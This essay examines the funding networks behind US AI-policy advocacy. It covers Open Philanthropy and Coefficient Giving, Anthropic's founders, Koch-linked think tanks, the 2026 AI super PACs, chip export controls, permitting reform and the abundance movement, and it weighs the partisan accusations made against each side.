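In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of AI safety groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Open Philanthropy responded that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both.

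The money is concentrated, as Open Philanthropy admitted in a post asking for more funders. But Sacks's evidence that this money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence of philanthropy's effect. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the better observation to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors were trying to make the public fear extinction, they had little success.

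By 2026 the accusation centred on Anthropic. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, released in June, describes the company's founders and a handful of donors as a political machine aimed at the Trump administration, with Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving in the middle. The report's summary includes no reply from any of them. Bull Moose is a conservative group that wants aggressive federal preemption. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a critical blog post, notes that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million.

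Nearly nine tenths of the Bull Moose Project's headline figure for the "machine" is money that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged but not yet given. They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation, and the Bull Moose Project uses the same number. Some of the money may well go to politics or AI safety, but some would probably go to global health work, such as buying malaria nets.

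Coefficient Giving has supposedly distributed $3.9 billion so far. That is close to Transformer's figure for the organisation's total giving, so it presumably includes global health and animal welfare. Yet Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, says that effective altruist groups have spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The claim about Moskovitz's own politics is more plausible. Bull Moose counts $135 million in political donations from him, all to Democrats.

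Buzzetti also calls the groups "backed by Anthropic", which mostly reverses the order of events. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, and Moskovitz then backed Anthropic. There is still a conflict of interest. If Moskovitz keeps his promise about the returns, a more valuable Anthropic means more money for philanthropy, so Coefficient Giving has some reason to want the company to do well even if he makes no personal profit. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the broader charge when Smith (2026) raised it in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that his staff also compared notes with the OpenAI Foundation.

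Two groups in the safety movement make the simple version of the theory hard to believe. Bull Moose lists the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, among the network's front groups. But in November 2026 the centre signed a public statement against Anthropic and announced it under the headline *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her complaint seems more worrying than Bull Moose's, because a funder with friends at an AI company could easily favour moderate critics over radical ones without anyone planning it. But funders turn groups down for many reasons, and Elmore has an obvious interest in the question.

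The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, has applied the same theory to the press and the civil service. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported in September that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. "Allies" is a loose word that can cover an investor, a former colleague or someone who just agrees with the company about risk.

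An earlier, more specific Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, showed that Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at newsrooms such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. The programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Tarbell's director said that neither donors nor the centre had any say over the stories. The Examiner found that fellows often wrote about deepfakes, self-harm, cheating and the energy use of data centres. These are largely the everyday harms that the critics in Politico had expected Open Philanthropy to push off the agenda, so it is hard for both accusations to be right.

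The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which fits badly with Bull Moose's portrayal of a partisan machine. One of the Republican hosts, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon said that host offices decide what fellows work on and that it takes no policy positions.

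Koch has the more straightforward conflict of interest. His company sells fuel and builds data centres, and looser energy rules would help it directly. Safety rules would cost both Anthropic and its competitors money, so Moskovitz would profit only if the rules hurt the competitors more. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, makes a further argument against the profit theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is strong evidence that Anthropic and its investors didn't invent the worry, but it doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's money led Congress to spend more time on it.

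### The 2026 elections

Journalists found a new pair of rivals in the congressional elections. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates, had put $72.3 million into AI-focused campaigning by 6 November 2026. About $27.9 million came from the side that wants lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards or curbs on the industry's power.

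Neither foundation appears among the main donors to the political groups fighting over AI regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network for lighter regulation, got $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. On the safety side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* quotes the researcher Molly White saying the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". In one Democratic primary in Manhattan, groups with links to the two companies spent more than $15 million for and against Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law.

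Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the results are weak evidence of whether the advertising worked.

Super PAC totals show even less about who pays for policy research, because they cover spending for or against candidates and leave out think tank grants, fellowships and lobbying. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET alone exceed the $72.3 million. American tax law also bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates, so the Charles Koch Foundation and Good Ventures would not appear on super PAC donor lists even if they had a strong interest in the outcome.

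The people behind the foundations have also been involved in elections more generally. Americans for Prosperity spent more than $157 million on the 2024 campaign, according to DeSmog. That is over twice what the AI super PACs spent in 2026, though it covered every issue the group cares about.

The published lists are also incomplete. Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million by early 2026, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, but the only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. So Moskovitz's absence from the lists doesn't prove that he gave nothing. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the safety side for this secrecy, even though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. It pointed out that Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors, while the nonprofit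 it funds, Build American AI, almost certainly has other donors that it doesn't name.

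## Where the two networks agree, share people and meet

Think tanks that take Koch money are on both sides of the argument over selling advanced chips to China. Open Philanthropy's grantees mostly want tighter limits, and the Koch-supported Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has been one of their allies in the debate in Congress.

### Export controls

In August 2026 Samuel Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), signed a letter asking House Republican leaders to put three bills into the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the existing export limits on the most advanced chips into law and allow sales of other advanced chips only if they did not help an adversary's military or leave American buyers short. The Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies a chip's location, to catch smugglers, and the MATCH Act would press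 allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. According to FAI's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), no more than eight members had voted against any of the bills in committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed the same three bills in its *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

Others on the Koch side were trying to stop two of those bills. The R Street Institute argued against the MATCH Act the month a House committee passed it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Wall Street Journal in May 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Charles Koch helped to found, had earlier welcomed the partial repeal of President Biden's "diffusion rule", which restricted chip exports to much of the world. Cato analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt also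 asked in *Trump Administration Reportedly Targeting Key AI Export Regulation* whether Trump would lift the rule's limits on exporting model weights.

The groups that Open Philanthropy funds disagree much less. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025. It allowed them again in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the Senate. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress thought the April restriction was overdue, since more than a million H20s had gone to China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) opposed the December decision. It calculated that China could get almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the new rule, which caps exports of each chip at half its American sales (CNAS,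 2026). Congress wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to that policy, according to Lawfare.

So the Koch side is itself divided on chip controls, and FAI may be too. Dean Ball, a senior fellow there, supports tighter controls on chipmaking equipment but is more guarded about controls on the chips themselves. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Ball (2025) warned that chip controls threatened to cost Nvidia and AMD the worldwide community of developers on which their lead depends. Chilson and R Street make much the same point.

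Ball argues for controlling chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits. But the Netherlands lets some Chinese firms buy an older type for making ordinary chips, and Ball said the firms then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production. All of Huawei's AI chips depend on this older type. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials also cannot sell China equipment that their Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron can. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds", because American companies lose the sales and China gets the tools anyway. He would try diplomacy first and, if that failed, use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

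R Street Institute starts from nearly the same facts and concludes that the controls have failed. It cites research finding that the affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value and 8.6% of their revenue. Chinese chipmakers increased the domestic share of their equipment from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. R Street argues that the controls helped China's toolmakers by giving them a captive market. It also doubts that threatening allies will work. The Biden administration threatened ASML and Tokyo Electron with the same rule in 2024 and then exempted both. China provided 29% of ASML's sales in 2025 and over 40% of Tokyo Electron's.

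Both explanations of China's progress could be true. A country that can still buy most of the tools it needs, but expects to lose access to them, has good reason to buy them now and build its own for later. The important question is how many advanced chips China would have made without controls, and we can't answer it from the growth of its toolmakers.

R Street's claim about AI models is less convincing. R Street notes that by March 2026 the best Chinese model was within 2.7% of the leading American one, and argues that this couldn't have happened if a lack of chips were holding China back. But Chinese companies had been getting chips. Fist estimated that 100,000 controlled processors were smuggled into China in 2024, and Hammond's letter cites reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was trained on banned Nvidia hardware. If so, Chinese developers thought the chips were worth breaking the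 rules for. That counts against the view that the present controls work well, but it isn't evidence that chips don't matter. In *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), CNAS answered another critic by calling the controls a "strategic speed bump" and pointing out that DeepSeek's founder had named them as his company's biggest constraint.

The supporters also have different reasons. Hammond and his co-signers, from American Compass and Heritage Action, wrote about American dominance, military power and a shortage of chips at home. Georgetown's CSET shares the worry about China but adds in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that if democracies control the production of advanced chips, they can ensure that AI is developed "safely and ethically". These reasons lead to the same vote on the MATCH Act, but they could lead to different votes later. If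 China offered a verifiable agreement to limit dangerous AI development in exchange for chips, someone who supported the controls for safety might well accept, while someone who wanted American dominance probably would not.

Chilson also had opponents outside the safety movement. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied to him in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*. Chilson had argued that the AI OVERWATCH Act would make American companies less competitive and could lose the United States the AI race. Sobolik answered that the controls didn't seem to be doing Nvidia much harm, since its chief executive was boasting of exponential growth in demand. Free traders and China hawks on the American right had been having this argument since long before frontier models became a concern.

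### Capable government and faster permits

Export controls depend on capable officials to enforce them. Fist wanted a dedicated government team to predict China's next bottleneck about six months ahead, so that officials could act before companies got around the rules by stockpiling. Open Philanthropy makes the same state-capacity argument for paying Horizon fellows.

Chilson and Smith also want technical staff in government who understand AI, but to look for rules to relax, whereas Fist's team would look for things to block. In their 2025 comment to the White House, they proposed a federal "sandbox" in which agencies would temporarily relax particular rules while a company tried out an AI product. The sandbox's staff would draft the agreements, monitor the companies and advocate for innovation inside government. Chilson and Smith would also tell each agency's chief AI officer to concentrate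 on putting AI to use.

People on the Koch side also disagree about federal testing of frontier models. R Street's Adam Thierer is keener on it than Chilson and Smith are.

Faster permitting is easier to agree on. Chilson and Smith report that two thirds of federal environmental reviews take longer than the two years the law allows. Connecting a new power plant to the grid is also slow. Texas added 25 gigawatts of generation between 2021 and 2023, while PJM, the much larger grid in the eastern United States, added 15. Chilson and Smith credit Texas's lead to connecting plants quickly and telling them to cut output when the grid is overloaded, whereas other grids study and upgrade the network first. They want every new plant and every large new user, such as a data centre, connected within a year.

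Energy permitting is also one of the areas where Coefficient Giving's Abundance & Growth Fund hopes to change policy. The fund argues on grounds of economic growth and innovation, and has no obvious preference for one fuel. Chilson and Smith likewise ask for faster approval of "all energy sources".

Americans for Prosperity has a narrower idea of what permitting reform is for. It told its members that reform would bring reliable power to regions with many data centres, along with new pipelines and more exports of crude oil and liquefied natural gas, according to DeSmog. The group also campaigned for the 2025 budget law that cut tax credits for clean energy. DeSmog cites an analysis that found developers cancelled power projects with a combined capacity of 266 gigawatts that year, 93% of them clean energy. Some would have failed anyway. But if the law caused even a modest share of the cancellations,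 the group's campaign for it undermined its own effort to get more power to data centres. A libertarian could fairly reply that ending a subsidy is different from creating a barrier.

### The abundance movement

The two networks have the most in common on housing, energy and science policy, all of which are part of the abundance movement. Open Philanthropy launched the Abundance & Growth Fund in early 2025 with at least $120 million to spend over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it. This modestly increased Good Ventures' spending on such work, from about $15 million a year to about $20 million.

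Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the fund with a calculation that few free-market think tanks would use. Open Philanthropy wants each dollar it spends to do about 2,100 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On this scale, it values one additional home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000, so a housing grant qualifies if it leads to roughly one new home for every $200 spent. That is possible only because a successful campaign to change a zoning law can produce thousands of homes. Ordinary funding for scientific research does about 70 times as much good as the same benchmark, so a science-policy grant has to do some 30 times better than paying for more research. Berger accepted that people could reasonably doubt whether it would.

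A libertarian can support the same zoning reform without this arithmetic, on the grounds that people should be free to build on their own land. By his own reasoning, Berger should stop funding housing if something else would do more good per dollar, but the libertarian would still object to the zoning law.

The abundance movement's annual conference in Washington is the best-documented place where the two sides meet. Open Philanthropy gave $10,000 to the Inclusive Abundance Initiative to support the Abundance Conference. It classified the grant as work on potential risks from advanced AI, although the conference is about housing, energy and infrastructure. The grant was tiny by Open Philanthropy's standards, and the classification may only reflect which team had the budget.

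The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that investigates corporate influence on government, published *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?*, a report on the movement's funders, to coincide with the 2025 conference. In it, the group's researcher Henry Burke says that most people in the movement don't mind appearing beside groups funded by technology magnates, Trump supporters and "oil barons", who presumably include Charles Koch. The group's director, Jeff Hauser, thinks wealthy people who already wanted deregulation have given an old agenda a fashionable new name. The group also worked with the Open Markets Institute on a report arguing that the movement's policies avoid the root causes of inequality and let corporations consolidate more power.

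Hauser's description fits Americans for Prosperity better than it fits Open Philanthropy, which had funded housing reform for years before abundance became a popular slogan. But the critics are right that much of the movement depends on a few very rich people. In a fundraising pitch obtained by The American Prospect, Zack Rosen, co-founder of the Abundance Network, claimed $260 million a year in commitments from three donors: $120 million from the former hedge fund manager John Arnold, $100 million from Steve Ballmer, formerly of Microsoft, and $40 million from Moskovitz.

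These figures are unreliable. Rosen told the magazine that the total was an estimate, that Arnold's share was wrong and that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million. The figure for Moskovitz also looks doubtful, because the Abundance & Growth Fund's budget averages $40 million a year and Good Ventures provides only half of it. Rosen may have credited Moskovitz with other people's money. The magazine also names Michael Bloomberg and the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen as significant donors but doesn't mention Koch. Koch may well have funded think tanks that attend the conference, but that is a much looser connection than funding the movement.

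### Groups and people with ties to both

Two of Open Philanthropy's grantees, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), have also taken Koch money. Both have many donors and work on far more than AI, so the Koch money may have paid for work unrelated to AI, such as foreign policy research. Despite taking Koch money, CNAS evidently doesn't share R Street's view of chip exports.

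Caleb Watney's career is a clearer example of movement between the two networks. He took a master's degree in economics at George Mason University while a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from the Charles Koch Foundation. He then became a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute and later ran innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank. In 2022 he co-founded the Institute for Progress, where he managed work on AI, skilled immigration and how governments fund science. Open Philanthropy was one of its early supporters. When Coefficient Giving put him in charge of its American AI policy grants in July 2026, he said philanthropy should keep "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and help thoughtful people debate the tradeoffs.

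Dean Ball also worked at Mercatus, and between his time there and at FAI he was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he helped draft the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. It combined faster permits for data centres with tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, so both networks found something in it to like. Americans for Prosperity said the plan would ensure that America leads the world. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had asked the White House in March to deny advantages to America's adversaries, and the plan included that commitment.

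DeSmog treats Ball's career as evidence of Koch influence on the White House. By that standard, Watney's would be evidence of Koch influence on Coefficient Giving, which hardly anyone believes. A simpler explanation is that Mercatus has trained many people in technology policy, a field with few jobs. Still, Watney distributes Coefficient Giving's money, and it helps that he has worked with people who disagree with it. He will know which of them might be persuaded, and he is less likely to mistake an ordinary libertarian for an industry lobbyist.

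### Money across political lines

Watney's new employer has found it difficult to fund conservatives. After the 2024 elections, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were unclear and might change. He rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of centre. It still funded plenty of work involving Republicans, including Horizon fellowships.

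Muehlhauser also denied that this had left good projects without money. His team regularly recommended conservative groups to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that in years of looking his team had found only a few proposals likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

Critics within effective altruism thought Muehlhauser was confusing cause and effect. They argued that people deciding whether to start a conservative AI safety group would know that the largest funder might refuse them and that Open Philanthropy would then have to find another donor. Some would never apply, which to Muehlhauser would look like a shortage of good proposals. One critic estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said the estimate was wrong, particularly for AI policy, but gave no figure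 of his own.

The critics probably have the stronger argument, because a funder can't easily count the applications that its reputation discouraged. Moskovitz and Tuna could address the objection without funding politics they dislike. They would only need to say clearly what they won't fund, so that other donors know where they are needed. Muehlhauser did not specify which kinds of advocacy Good Ventures had ruled out, and when Coefficient Giving announced Watney's appointment, it did not say whether those limits would apply to him.
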